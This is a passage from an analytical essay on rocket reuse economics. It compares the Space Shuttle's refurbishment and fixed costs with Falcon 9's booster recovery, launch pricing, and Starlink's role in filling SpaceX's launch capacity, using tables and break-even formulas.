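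Most of the saving from reuse comes from the first few flights. If the vehicle costs $100 million, flying it ten times saves $90 million per flight, and flying it a hundred times saves only $9 million more per flight. The saving per flight can't exceed the cost of the vehicle, but the added costs of reuse can. A vehicle can therefore fly dozens of times and still lose money if refurbishment is expensive or if it flies too rarely to spread the fixed costs.

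The Shuttle's N was high. Its five orbiters made 135 flights, an average of 27 each. That is far short of 100, but it avoids 96% of the cost of building a new orbiter for every flight. In 1971, GAO put the price of an orbiter at about $250 million (roughly $1.1 billion in 2010 dollars), or about $41 million per flight in 2010 dollars. Even if the orbiters had cost three times that much, B/N would have been only about a tenth of the average cost per flight of $1.2 billion.

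### Refurbishment and the standing workforce

R was much larger than NASA had planned. In 1975, NASA expected to prepare an orbiter for its next flight in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days.

The heat shield was one reason reuse did not lower costs. About 30,000 tiles protected the orbiter during reentry, and they had to be very light and reusable. On the first flight, 16 came off and 148 others were damaged. Technicians had to inspect the tiles after every mission and repair or replace many of them. The main engines also needed far more maintenance than planned. NASA had hoped they would fly many times between overhauls, but it routinely removed them for inspection. According to a historian quoted by the Columbia board, engine and tile problems had each delayed the first launch by a year.

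The military's requirements made the heat shield harder to design. The Air Force wanted to launch from California, circle the Earth once over the poles and land back where it started. The Earth would turn during that orbit, so the orbiter had to be able to glide 1,100 miles sideways on its way down. This required large triangular wings and stronger protection from heat. NASA had accepted these requirements to get the military's payloads and a high flight rate, which would have lowered F/n. But the requirements also increased R.

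Slow refurbishment then limited the flight rate. An orbiter that needs 67 days of work and spends a week in space can fly about five times a year, so a fleet of four could make fewer than 20 flights a year even without other delays. If refurbishment had taken 10 working days, each orbiter could have flown about 17 times a year.

Saving money on development made the Shuttle more expensive to fly. NASA chose solid-fuel boosters largely because they were cheaper to develop, though it expected them to cost more to operate. It also had to buy a new external tank for every flight, and GAO had warned in 1973 that the tank might cost twice as much as NASA estimated.

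F was probably the largest problem. According to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011), the programme needed 35,000 people to service and maintain the vehicles. NASA had to keep most of them whether or not a Shuttle flew, and Pielke's yearly figures show how little spending depended on the number of flights:

| Year | Flights | Spending, 2010 dollars | Spending per flight |
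|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 9 | $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1997 | 8 | $4.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 1999 | 3 | $3.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 2003 | 1 | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 2004 | 0 | $5.0 billion | – |

NASA spent only about 7% more on the Shuttle in 1997, when it flew eight times, than in 1999, when it flew three times. These comparisons are rough because spending is by fiscal year and flights are by calendar year, and the 2004 figure includes work to make the Shuttle safe after an accident.

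At the Shuttle's average flight rate, $3.8 billion a year came to about $840 million per flight. If nearly all of that was fixed cost, the promised 48 flights a year would have lowered it to $79 million per flight. But NASA could not have made 48 flights a year with the same staff and facilities, because many of the staff were doing the refurbishment. This blurs the line between R and F. The salary of a technician who replaces tiles looks like a cost of each flight, but it is the same in a year with no flights.

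In the early 1990s, Pielke and Byerly used the Shuttle programme's first years to forecast its next twenty. They expected eight flights a year at a yearly cost of $6.2 billion, or about $800 million per flight. NASA spent $4.7 billion a year, about a quarter less than forecast, but it made only 4.7 flights a year, about 40% fewer than forecast, so each one cost about $1 billion.

Much larger rockets would also need a high rate of reuse, according to a 2026 analysis for the Aerospace Corporation by Jones, Arredondo and colleagues. They calculated that such rockets could be economically viable above certain thresholds of reuse, and added that the rockets would need new markets to fill them.

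### One launcher for everything

On 4 July 1982, after only four test flights, President Ronald Reagan declared that the Shuttle would be fully operational from its next flight. He also made it the primary launch system for military and civilian government missions, which gave NASA a large captive market.

NASA also wanted commercial customers, partly because Ariane was competing for them. It charged $42 million per launch, which according to the Columbia board was less than a third of the actual cost. By the end of 1985, the Shuttle had launched 24 communications satellites, and NASA had orders for 44 more commercial launches.

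NASA had no idle capacity that might have justified such a low price. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nine flights a year had already strained the system. NASA had planned 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The two crew-training simulators could support only 12 to 15 flights a year, and spare parts were scarce. Some contract staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious error that drained liquid oxygen from a Shuttle less than five minutes before its planned launch.

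Because every customer shared the same few vehicles, one customer's delay also affected many others. When the owner of a Westar communications satellite asked for a later launch, NASA had to make major changes to the payloads of four flights.

On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. A joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters had failed after an unusually cold night. NASA did not launch another Shuttle for 32 months. The American government lost much of its access to space, because its policy of using the Shuttle as the country's main launcher had left few expendable rockets to take over. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that this reliance had put relentless pressure on NASA to fly more often, and recommended that the country avoid depending on a single launch system again.

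Reagan announced on 15 August 1986 that the Shuttle would no longer launch commercial satellites, though NASA kept an exception for those important to national security or foreign policy. More than 20 communications satellites moved from the Shuttle to commercial expendable rockets, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, and Ariane was ready to take much of that business. The Pentagon moved about 20 navigation satellites to a new medium-sized expendable rocket. It also raised the number of Titan IVs it planned to use, which could lift about as much as the Shuttle, from ten to 23.

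These changes made the country less dependent on the Shuttle but left fewer payloads over which to spread its fixed costs. NASA had once planned up to 60 flights a year. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991) reports that NASA had by then cut its planned maximum to 10, while the programme still took more than a quarter of the agency's budget.

The Shuttle's brief hold on American launches came from government orders and subsidised prices. When the government withdrew them, commercial and military customers went back to single-use rockets. NASA kept the Shuttle for crews, science and later the construction of the International Space Station. It lost a second orbiter, Columbia, and its crew of seven in February 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011.

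## Falcon 9: how reuse lowered the cost of a launch

The loss of Columbia also led NASA to stop designing its own vehicles for carrying cargo to orbit. In 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the Shuttle would fly only until the International Space Station was complete, and told NASA to look for commercial companies to supply the station afterwards. NASA had been studying replacements for the Shuttle since the 1990s, and the bigger designs would have cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. It now set aside $500 million for companies willing to share the cost and the risk.

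One of them was SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002. When NASA chose it in 2006, it had not yet put anything into orbit.

### NASA's fixed-price contracts

NASA usually bought rockets and spacecraft on cost-plus contracts, in which the government repays whatever the contractor spends and adds a fee. The taxpayer bears any overrun, so the contractor has little reason to avoid one. For station cargo, NASA used fixed-price agreements instead. It specified what it wanted delivered, left the design to each company, and paid set amounts as the company reached agreed milestones. The company paid for any overrun but kept the rocket, which it could sell to other customers.

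Zapata reports in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* that between 2006 and 2011, NASA paid SpaceX $396 million towards Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo capsule, and SpaceX added $454 million. Taxpayers therefore covered a little under half of the development costs, whereas European governments had covered all of them for Ariane. The approach also wasted some money, because another company in the programme, Rocketplane Kistler, got no further than its early funding.

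The larger sum came in 2008, two years before Falcon 9 first flew, when NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion, or about $133 million each. That price covered the capsule as well as the rocket. By 2011, SpaceX was advertising the rocket alone for $54 million, according to *Private Rocket Price Check*.

NASA also benefited from the arrangement. By mid-2017 it had paid SpaceX about $89,000 for each kilogram delivered to the station, in 2017 dollars and counting a failed flight as delivering nothing. Zapata estimates the equivalent figure for the Shuttle at about $272,000.

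### A rocket for $390 million

SpaceX spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9, plus $90 million on Falcon 1, a much smaller rocket from which it learned part of what it needed to build Falcon 9. NASA checked these figures. Its cost model had predicted that developing Falcon 9 in the traditional way would cost $3.977 billion, and writers on spaceflight have cited the tenfold difference ever since.

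Much of that difference came from bad inputs, such as NASA's analysts counting some of the rocket's structure as electronics. The analysts ran the model again after visiting the factory. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the new estimates as $1,383 million under a cost-plus contract and $443 million under a fixed-price one. The cost-plus estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and contingency, which the fixed-price estimate excludes. Without those items, the cost-plus estimate falls to $900 million, about twice the fixed-price figure.

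The model can't explain the remaining factor of two either, because that difference comes from the analysts' inputs. They assumed that a fixed-price project would have an efficient team, stable requirements and no government oversight, and those assumptions lowered the predicted cost. The $390 million that SpaceX spent is much better evidence than any of the estimates.

SpaceX said its costs were low because it employed fewer people, had fewer layers of management and made most things itself. It estimated that every dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor cost it three to five dollars after the subcontractor's overhead and profit. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Harry Jones, 2018) also attributes most of the savings to in-house manufacture. United Launch Alliance instead assembled rockets from the work of hundreds of subcontractors in dozens of places, which helped it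 keep political support. Falcon 9's design was also simple. Its booster has nine identical engines, so SpaceX could make one type of engine in large numbers. Jones adds that SpaceX's young engineers worked a lot of unpaid overtime, which lowers the wage bill without making the work more efficient.

Falcon 9 was already cheap as an expendable rocket, before SpaceX began reusing it. Jones, a NASA engineer, wrote in 2018 that launch prices had fallen steeply and that reuse had not yet contributed to the fall.

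Making Falcon 9 reusable cost far more than developing the original rocket. Payload's *Rocket Development Costs by Vehicle* puts the cost of developing reusability at about $1 billion, which brought the total development cost to $1.4 billion.

### How a booster comes back

SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster for the first time in December 2015. In March 2017 it launched a communications satellite for the operator SES on a used booster, which had launched a cargo capsule the year before. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had made about 650 orbital launches, more than 540 of them on used boosters.

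The booster B1067 made its 37th flight on 25 August 2026, which was still the record in October (Mogg, 2026, *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected*). SpaceX had designed this version for ten flights without major refurbishment. *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (Space Daily, 2026) compares B1067, which made its first 36 flights in barely five years, with the shuttle Discovery, which flew 39 times in 27 years.

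The booster's return is much less demanding than Discovery's was. It separates about two and a half minutes after liftoff, some 70 kilometres up, at a little over two kilometres a second, while a Shuttle orbiter returned from orbit at nearly eight. The energy a returning vehicle has to lose grows with the square of its speed, so each kilogram of the booster has less than a tenth as much to lose, and the booster doesn't need thousands of fragile heat-shield tiles.

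After separation, small gas thrusters turn the booster so its engines point in the direction of travel. It relights three of its nine engines to slow down before it reaches thicker air. Four lattice-shaped fins steer it as it falls, and a final burn brings it almost to a stop just as it touches down on its folding legs. On most flights it lands on an uncrewed ship several hundred kilometres out to sea, close to where it would have fallen anyway.

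The booster has to hold back propellant for these burns. If it weighs M when empty, its exhaust leaves at speed u and its engines must change its speed by v, then it needs

propellant = M(e^(v/u) − 1).

If a booster has an empty mass of 25 tonnes and an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, and must change its speed by 1.5 kilometres a second to land on a ship, it has to keep about 16 tonnes of propellant. These are round numbers, not SpaceX's. Flying back to the launch site takes another burn to reverse the booster's course. If that doubles the speed change, the reserve grows to 43 tonnes, which is why SpaceX uses ships for landings.

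Propellant saved for landing can't push the payload on the way up. The upper stage therefore starts out slower, has to burn more of its own propellant to reach orbit, and can carry less. The booster's legs, fins and stronger structure also add weight. But the booster never goes to orbit, so an extra tonne on it reduces the payload by only a fraction of a tonne. The Shuttle carried its wings and tiles to orbit, so every kilogram of them reduced its cargo by a kilogram.

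An expended Falcon 9 can lift about 23 tonnes to low Earth orbit. Musk said in 2020 that recovery reduced this by less than 40%. Jones and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation use a maximum of 17.5 tonnes for a Falcon 9 with a recovered booster, which is 23% less than the expended rocket can lift.

### The cost formula with real numbers

The last section split the cost of a reusable rocket's flight into B/N + R + E + F/n: the vehicle's cost spread over its flights, refurbishment, what each flight uses up, and a share of the yearly fixed costs. The researcher Brian Basson published an estimate in August 2026 that fits the first three terms. The figures here come from SmallSat News's *Financial Modeling Validates SpaceX Falcon 9 Booster Economics and Margins* (2026).

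| Part of the formula | Basson's estimate | Per flight |
|---|---|---|
| B/N, the booster | $30 million over 25 flights | $1.2 million |
| R, refurbishment | $0.3 million after each flight but the last | $0.3 million |
| E, upper stage | Midpoint of a range | $8.0 million |
| E, launch site, recovery and ground work | | $3.0 million |
| E, fairing | Partly reused | $1.0 million |
| E, propellant | | $0.25 million |
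| F/n, fixed costs | Left out | – |
| Total | | $13.7 million |

The fairing is the shell that protects the payload on the way up. SpaceX recovers it too.

The booster used to be most of the cost of the rocket, but it is now about a tenth of this total. Flying it 37 times, the current record, instead of 25 saves only another $0.4 million per flight. More than half of the remaining cost is the upper stage, which SpaceX still throws away.

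Falcon 9's biggest advantage over the Shuttle is its low refurbishment cost. In 2020, Musk put this cost at $250,000, even lower than Basson's figure. According to *How much does it cost to launch a reused Falcon 9?*, an article from August of that year, technicians X-rayed the tanks for cracks, cleaned soot out of the engine turbines and occasionally replaced a turbine wheel, but almost never a whole engine. Refurbishment had become much cheaper since 2017, when SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that refurbishing the first reflown booster had cost "substantially less than half" as much as a new one, which could still mean more than $10 million.

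But $250,000 seems suspiciously low for refurbishing a booster. It would pay only a couple of people for a year, and in 2020 a booster took about two months to get ready, hardly less than an orbiter in 1985. Musk was probably counting only the extra spending on each refurbishment. If SpaceX employs the technicians whether or not a booster comes back, their salaries belong in F, as most of the Shuttle workforce's did, although SpaceX spreads them over many more flights.

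### What a launch costs SpaceX

Four estimates are in circulation, and they range from under $14 million to $28 million mainly because they measure different things.

| Source of estimate | Year | Cost per launch | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2020 | $15 million | A new upper stage ($10 million), propellant, helium, recovery, and refurbishment of the booster and fairing |
| Christopher Couluris, SpaceX | 2020 | $28 million | "Everything", without a breakdown |
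| Eurospace | 2024 | $28 million | Workforce, plus depreciation of boosters, fairings, factories and launch sites |
| Brian Basson | 2026 | $13.7 million | As above, with a share of the booster but no factories or launch sites |

Musk's figure is a marginal cost that treats the booster as already paid for. Basson's figure includes the booster, but the booster's share is so small that the two figures are nearly the same. Neither includes the cost of the factory, so subtracting either one from the launch price would overstate SpaceX's profit.

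Couluris, who managed vehicle integration at SpaceX, gave a figure that is probably the full launch cost. Alexandre Najjar, a consultant, quoted it in SpaceNews later that year. He thought $30 million was about right for a booster on its second flight and that later flights would cost much less.

In a personal opinion piece in SpaceNews in 2024, Pierre Lionnet, research director of the European space industry's trade association, Eurospace, put the cost of a Starlink launch at $28 million, excluding the satellites. SpaceX had said that Starlink broke even in 2023. In Eurospace's financial model, that was possible only if each launch cost less than $50 million, satellites included. Musk's statements implied that the satellites on each rocket cost $17–18 million, which left roughly $30 million for the launch. Lionnet considered $28 million a cautious figure and noted that other analysts went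 as low as $20 million. Eurospace has no access to SpaceX's books, so the estimate depends on what the company has said about Starlink's finances and the cost of its satellites.

The two $28 million estimates are hard to reconcile because SpaceX made about 25 launches in 2020 and about 130 in 2024. If the marginal cost was $15 million in both years, the remaining $13 million per launch implies yearly fixed costs of $325 million in 2020 and $1.7 billion in 2024. SpaceX did add launch capacity in those years, but a fivefold rise in the fixed costs of flying the same rocket seems too large. Either Couluris's "everything" left something out or Eurospace was too cautious and estimated too high. The best guess for the full cost in 2024 seems to be between $20 million and $30 million, and it may have fallen since.

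The cost per launch could also rise again if Falcon 9 flew less often. *A vision of the future* (Wall, 2026) reports that in November 2026 SpaceX launched no Starlink satellites on Falcon 9, the first such month since November 2022. Suppose Falcon 9's fixed costs are $500 million a year, like those of the invented provider in the first section. They would add about $3 million to each launch if spread over the 165 launches of 2025, but nearly $12 million if spread over only the 43 that did not carry Starlink satellites.

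### Two flights or ten

Rocket makers argued for years about whether reuse saved money. United Launch Alliance calculated that a booster would have to fly about ten times before reuse paid off. Musk replied in August 2020 that SpaceX roughly broke even with two flights per booster and was "definitely ahead with 3".

The condition for reuse in the last section left out the payload that a rocket gives up in order to land. To include it, measure everything against an expendable rocket. Let b be the booster's share of that rocket's cost, r the cost of recovery and refurbishment as a share of the same total, and p the fraction of the payload lost. A launch with a booster that flies N times costs b/N + (1 − b) + r and carries 1 − p as much. It is cheaper per kilogram when

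b(1 − 1/N) > r + p,

so the break-even number of flights is b/(b − r − p).

Musk has said that the booster is about 60% of the rocket's cost. He put recovery and refurbishment at less than 10%.

| Payload lost | Recovery and refurbishment | Flights to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 10% | 6 |
| 40% | 14% | 10 |

If we take Musk's two limits as the actual values, reuse breaks even at six flights, not two or three. His claim requires a payload loss well under 40%. The 17.5 tonnes that Jones and colleagues use suggests the loss is that low, so he was right, but with less room than he implied. United Launch Alliance's figure of ten flights comes from assumptions only slightly more pessimistic than Musk's limits. The saving and the penalties are nearly the same size, so a few percentage points change the result greatly.

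The payload penalty also matters only to customers who need the lost capacity. A customer with a five-tonne satellite loses nothing when a rocket's capacity drops from 23 tonnes to 17, and for that customer reuse saves money by the booster's second flight. A heavy military satellite bound for a high orbit, the kind United Launch Alliance relied on for its income, may need the rocket's full capacity.

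Whether reuse pays off also depends on the flight rate, which the table omits. A $30 million booster that flies ten times saves about $26 million per flight after refurbishment and recovery costs. SpaceX spent $1 billion developing reuse, which takes roughly 40 such flights to recoup. At its 2025 rate, SpaceX makes that many flights in three months. United Launch Alliance was making fewer than ten launches a year, so it would have needed more than four years, before interest. If each of its boosters had flown ten times, it would also have needed less than one new booster a year, but it would still have had to keep its booster factory open.

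United Launch Alliance's answer was therefore probably right for its own business. SpaceX could reach a different one because it was about to fill most of its rockets with its own satellites.

### Why the price did not follow the cost

SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for $54 million in 2011, $62 million in 2018 and $74 million in 2026. In 2020, a customer who accepted a used booster could pay about $50 million. US consumer prices rose somewhat faster than the list price over the whole period, so a launch became slightly cheaper in real terms. SpaceX's own costs fell much more. A launch on a new booster cost the company about $50 million in 2020. By any of the estimates above, a launch on a used one costs little more than half of that, and possibly much less.

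Musk said in 2017 that one reason was that SpaceX had to recover what it had spent developing reuse. Spread over the more than 540 flights made on used boosters by 2026, that spending comes to less than $2 million per flight.

The better explanation is that customers compare SpaceX's price with the price of the next-best rocket, not with SpaceX's costs. If the cheapest alternative costs $100 million, SpaceX would win the contract at either $74 million or $50 million, so charging the lower price would give up $24 million in revenue.

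A lower price would earn SpaceX more only if it brought in enough new business. With a marginal cost of $15 million, each launch contributes $59 million towards fixed costs and profit if SpaceX charges $74 million, but only $35 million if it charges $50 million. If all 43 launches without Starlink satellites in 2025 had sold at list price, SpaceX would have needed about 73 at the lower price to earn the same amount. The 30 extra launches would probably have been hard to find. Captive demand in China, Russia and Europe does not respond to SpaceX's prices, and a satellite operator also has to pay for the satellite, ground stations and insurance, so a cheaper launch makes only a modest difference to whether a project goes ahead.

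SpaceX did cut its prices where it saw a chance to win customers. In August 2019 it lowered the price of a shared ride for small satellites from $2.25 million for 150 kilograms to $1 million for 200 kilograms, a fall of two-thirds per kilogram. Companies with small rockets were competing for those customers, and SpaceX had spare room on its rockets that it could sell at almost no marginal cost.

Some competitors have complained that SpaceX sells launches below cost to drive them out. Lionnet finds this implausible, since a company that lost money on every launch could not have afforded so many for Starlink. He estimates that SpaceX makes at least $30 million on a cheap commercial launch and $50–60 million on one for a government agency. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* describes research by the economists Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli,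 who expect launch costs to keep falling steeply but caution that a profit-maximising monopoly could push prices up.

### Where $2,700 per kilogram comes from

In its prospectus, SpaceX credits NASA with the finding that the first version of Falcon 9, in 2010, reduced the cost of launch to about $2,700 per kilogram. This was 85% below a historical average of $18,500. The numbers come from Harry Jones's 2018 paper. Jones took the price and the maximum payload from SpaceX's website in January 2018 and divided one by the other:

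$62 million ÷ 22,800 kg ≈ $2,720 per kilogram.

SpaceX is in effect quoting its own website, by way of NASA. The date is also wrong, because Jones listed each rocket under the year of its first flight, and the Falcon 9 of 2010 was much smaller and could lift only about ten tonnes. At $54 million, it cost more than $5,000 per kilogram.

A worse problem with the division is that the price and the payload are for different kinds of launch. SpaceX says in the same prospectus that Falcon 9 can lift about 23 tonnes "when fully expendable", and it defines payload capacity as a theoretical figure from computer simulations. The list price is for a launch on which SpaceX gets its booster back, so no customer can launch 23 tonnes for that price.

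A payload that SpaceX has flown gives a fairer figure. In June 2026 a Falcon 9 carried 29 Starlink satellites and landed its booster (Pearlman 2026, *Watch SpaceX set new rocket reuse record with 35th launch*). Jones and colleagues say the current satellites weigh about 575 kilograms each, so the load was about 16.7 tonnes.

| Launch price | Payload | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| $62 million (2018) | 22.8 tonnes, the expendable maximum | $2,720 |
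| $74 million (2026) | 22.8 tonnes, the expendable maximum | $3,250 |
| $74 million | 17.5 tonnes, the maximum with recovery | $4,230 |
| $74 million | 16.7 tonnes, flown in June 2026 | $4,440 |
| $74 million | 13.5 tonnes, SpaceX's average load in 2025 | $5,480 |
| $74 million | One five-tonne satellite | $14,800 |

The last row is closer to what many customers experience. Zou and Burch point out in *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market* that the buyer of a dedicated launch pays for the whole rocket and can't resell the unused capacity.

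The historical average covers rockets that first flew between 1970 and 2000, and Jones again divided prices by maximum payloads. Small, expensive rockets such as Pegasus, at $43,500 per kilogram, pull the average up. Russia's Proton cost $4,100 per kilogram and Ukraine's Zenit $4,400, both in 2018 dollars. In the same dollars, the June 2026 launch would have cost a customer roughly $3,400 per kilogram. Jones suspects that subsidies kept the Soviet-designed rockets cheap, and he may be right, but Western satellite operators could still buy them. Falcon 9 therefore offered those operators a good price, but not a drastically lower one.

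Reuse lowered SpaceX's own launch costs much more than the prices its customers pay. At a marginal cost of $15 million, the June 2026 launch cost SpaceX about $900 per kilogram. At Eurospace's full-cost figure of $28 million, it cost about $1,700 per kilogram. A company launching a rival to Starlink on the same rocket would pay about $4,400 per kilogram.

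## Starlink: the launch company as its own largest customer

Reusable boosters gave SpaceX more launch capacity than it could sell. In 2020, it made only 11 launches that were not for Starlink. The record-holding booster B1067 has averaged about seven flights a year, so two boosters flying that often could have made all 11.

SpaceX writes in its prospectus that it realised its capacity "would eventually outstrip demand from traditional space customers alone". The launch record supports this account, though a company selling shares has an incentive to make its past decisions look far-sighted.

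SpaceX could probably have made money from outside customers alone. Lionnet writes in SpaceNews that in a 2021 model by his trade association, Eurospace, reuse brought large profits after the seventh customer launch each year. If each flight saved about $26 million, as in the last section, 11 flights a year would also have repaid the $1 billion cost of developing reuse in less than four years, before interest. But SpaceX would have left most of its boosters' possible flights unused while still paying for its factories, pads and launch crews.

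### A network that keeps needing launches

Starlink sells internet access through satellites in low Earth orbit. Each satellite covers a small part of the ground and passes over it within minutes, so unbroken coverage takes hundreds of them. Users under the same satellite share its capacity, so serving millions of people takes thousands of satellites.

Starlink satellites last only about five years, so SpaceX has to keep launching even if the network stops growing. SpaceX had 11,100 in orbit by the end of September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. Replacing a fifth of them each year would take about 77 Falcon 9 launches of 29 satellites each, which is more launches than any other company made in 2025.

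| Year | SpaceX launches | For Starlink | For customers | Starlink's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 15% |
| 2020 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 56% |
| 2021 | 31 | 17 | 14 | 55% |
| 2022 | 61 | 34 | 27 | 56% |
| 2023 | 96 | 63 | 33 | 66% |
| 2024 | 134 | 89 | 45 | 66% |
| 2025 | 165 | 122 | 43 | 74% |

The totals from 2020 on appear in *SpaceX shatters its rocket launch record yet again*, and the split for 2023–2025 comes from the prospectus. The rest comes from a weaker source, the blog post *2025 Rocket Launches in Review*, which gives 89 Starlink launches for 2025, apparently repeating the 2024 figure.

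SpaceX made 152 more launches in 2025 than in 2019, and 120 of the extra launches were for Starlink. Outside demand also grew, with customer launches roughly quadrupling, but it stopped growing after 2024. Customer launches fell from 12 in the first quarter of 2025 to seven in the first quarter of 2026, when SpaceX made 33 launches of its own.

Starlink also keeps SpaceX's rockets and crews from sitting idle. When another customer's payload is late, SpaceX launches its own satellites instead. NASA had no such fallback when the Shuttle's customers were late.

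### Testing the loop

SpaceX says its falling costs and rising flight rate have given it a "compounding competitive advantage". By its account, more flights lower the cost of each flight, which lets SpaceX launch more satellites. The satellites bring in more subscribers, whose payments finance better rockets.

**Extra flights lower the average cost of a launch** by spreading the fixed costs. Suppose these are $500 million a year, as in the invented example from the first section, and the marginal cost is Musk's figure of $15 million. A launch then costs about $60 million on average at 11 launches a year, $35 million at 25 and $18 million at 165. Going from 165 to 330 would save only another $1.5 million per launch. Starlink probably reduced Falcon 9's average launch cost a lot in its first few years, and its additional launches probably reduce it much less now.

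The prospectus allows a rough check of Lionnet's estimates. SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which is mainly Starlink, had capital spending of $2.5 billion in 2023, $3.5 billion in 2024 and $4.2 billion in 2025. This should cover satellites, ground equipment and launches. It comes to about $39 million per Starlink launch in 2023 and 2024, and $34 million in 2025. Lionnet's estimates for 2024 imply $45–46 million for a launch and its satellites alone, so at least one of them seems too high. But the segment's capital spending may leave out the wear on boosters that SpaceX had already paid for, which would explain some of the gap.

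At the 2026 list price of $74 million per launch, the 122 Starlink launches of 2025 would have cost $9 billion, or about 80% of the Connectivity segment's revenue. At Lionnet's figure of $28 million per launch, they cost $3.4 billion. SpaceX could hardly have launched so many satellites at the price its customers pay.

Low launch costs were not enough to get Starlink started, and a competitor with an equally cheap rocket would also have needed patient investors. SpaceX launched the first satellites in 2019, but its Connectivity segment did not consistently make money until 2023 by the company's preferred measure of earnings, which excludes depreciation and share-based pay. SpaceX covered the early costs with earnings from its launch business and money from investors. It has raised more than $9 billion in equity for the launch and Connectivity businesses since 2002.

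Starlink grew from 2.3 million subscribers in 2023 to 8.9 million in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026), and to 13.6 million by the end of September 2026. More satellites made this growth possible, but lower prices also contributed. Average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 in early 2026, which SpaceX attributes mainly to international expansion and cheaper plans. The company has also begun to spend heavily on marketing.

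The growth has been profitable even at the lower prices. The segment's operating margin rose from 12% in 2023 to 39% in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports 38.6% for the second quarter of 2026, so the margin has levelled off, though on much higher revenue.

The part of the loop in which more subscribers bring in more money for rockets has worked only recently. Each segment's earnings, again before depreciation, minus its capital spending show roughly how much cash it produced or needed. The Space segment, which covers SpaceX's rockets and Dragon capsules, also pays for Starship research.

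| Earnings minus capital spending, $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | −0.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Space | −0.5 | −0.9 | −3.2 |

In 2023 both Starlink and the Space segment needed outside money. By 2025, Starlink's surplus covered nearly all of the Space segment's shortfall, which included spending on Starship research and new launch sites. It took six years from the first Starlink launches before subscribers were paying for most of the extra spending on rockets.

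That may not last, because the money could now go to AI instead. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that capital spending on SpaceX's AI business was $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than nine times the Connectivity segment's operating profit of $1.66 billion.

### Where the profit on a launch appears

By 2025, the Connectivity segment had almost three times the Space segment's revenue. The Space segment lost money.

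| $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space: revenue | 3.56 | 3.80 | 4.09 |
| Space: research, mainly on Starship | 1.54 | 1.84 | 3.00 |
| Space: operating result | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.66 |
| Connectivity: revenue | 3.87 | 7.60 | 11.39 |
| Connectivity: operating result | 0.47 | 2.01 | 4.42 |

The loss comes entirely from Starship. Without the $3.0 billion of research, the Space segment would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion in 2025. Lionnet thought SpaceX had probably made more than $1 billion on customer launches in 2023, enough to pay for 40 to 50 Starlink launches. He seems to have been right about the profit, since the segment earned $1.5 billion before research that year. But SpaceX spent the same amount on research, so the launch business had nothing left for Starlink.

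Even the $2.3 billion leaves out most of what the rockets did, because the Space segment records no revenue for Starlink launches. SpaceX capitalises the cost of these launches as part of the satellites, and the Connectivity segment records it as depreciation over the satellites' working lives.

The Space segment therefore earned its launch revenue from 43 of its 165 launches. The benefit of the other 122 appears in Starlink's results because Starlink gets its launches at cost. If SpaceX had charged Starlink the $74 million list price for launches that cost $28 million each, the extra $46 million per launch would have added $5.6 billion to the Space segment's 2025 result and turned its loss into a profit of about $5 billion.

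Starlink's profit would have fallen by less that year, because it spreads its launch costs over time. It averaged 65 launches a year from 2021 to 2025. If it depreciates each launch over five years, the higher price would have added about $3 billion to its 2025 costs and cut its operating profit that year from $4.4 billion to $1.4 billion. SpaceX's total profit would not have changed, because the money would only have moved between its own segments. The example somewhat overstates the effect on Starlink, because anyone buying 122 launches would get a discount, and at $74 million each Starlink would have bought fewer.

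Capitalising the launches also makes a growing network look more profitable than it would on a cash basis. The Connectivity segment recorded $2.4 billion of depreciation in 2025 but spent $4.2 billion on new satellites, launches and equipment.

The rule also complicates the evidence that launches are getting cheaper. In 2024, the Space segment's costs fell by $80 million because greater reuse reduced depreciation. They fell by another $99 million because SpaceX moved more launch overhead to the Connectivity segment as Starlink's share of launches grew, but this transfer did not reduce the company's total costs.

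### SpaceX's share without Starlink

SpaceX made half of the world's launches in 2025, but no other provider could have won the ones for Starlink. Taking them out of both SpaceX's launches and the world total of 329 from Jonathan's Space Pages gives

(165 − 122) ÷ (329 − 122) = 43 ÷ 207 ≈ 21%.

China made about 93 of those 207 launches, or 45%. Excluding the five Starship tests raises China's share by a percentage point and barely changes SpaceX's.

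The same adjustment halves SpaceX's share of mass to orbit. Its own payloads made up 1,901 of the 2,213 tonnes it carried in 2025, leaving 312 tonnes for customers. By BryceTech's figures, all other providers together carried about 487 tonnes. SpaceX carried about 39% of the mass that was not its own, compared with 82% of the total. The 39% estimate combines two counts, so it could be off by a few points.

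Starlink clearly accounts for most of SpaceX's lead. But 21% is not SpaceX's share of a competitive market, because many of the remaining 207 launches also served captive demand, such as Chinese and Russian government satellites. Excluding only Starlink also treats the US and China differently, since China was launching its own internet satellites in 2025.

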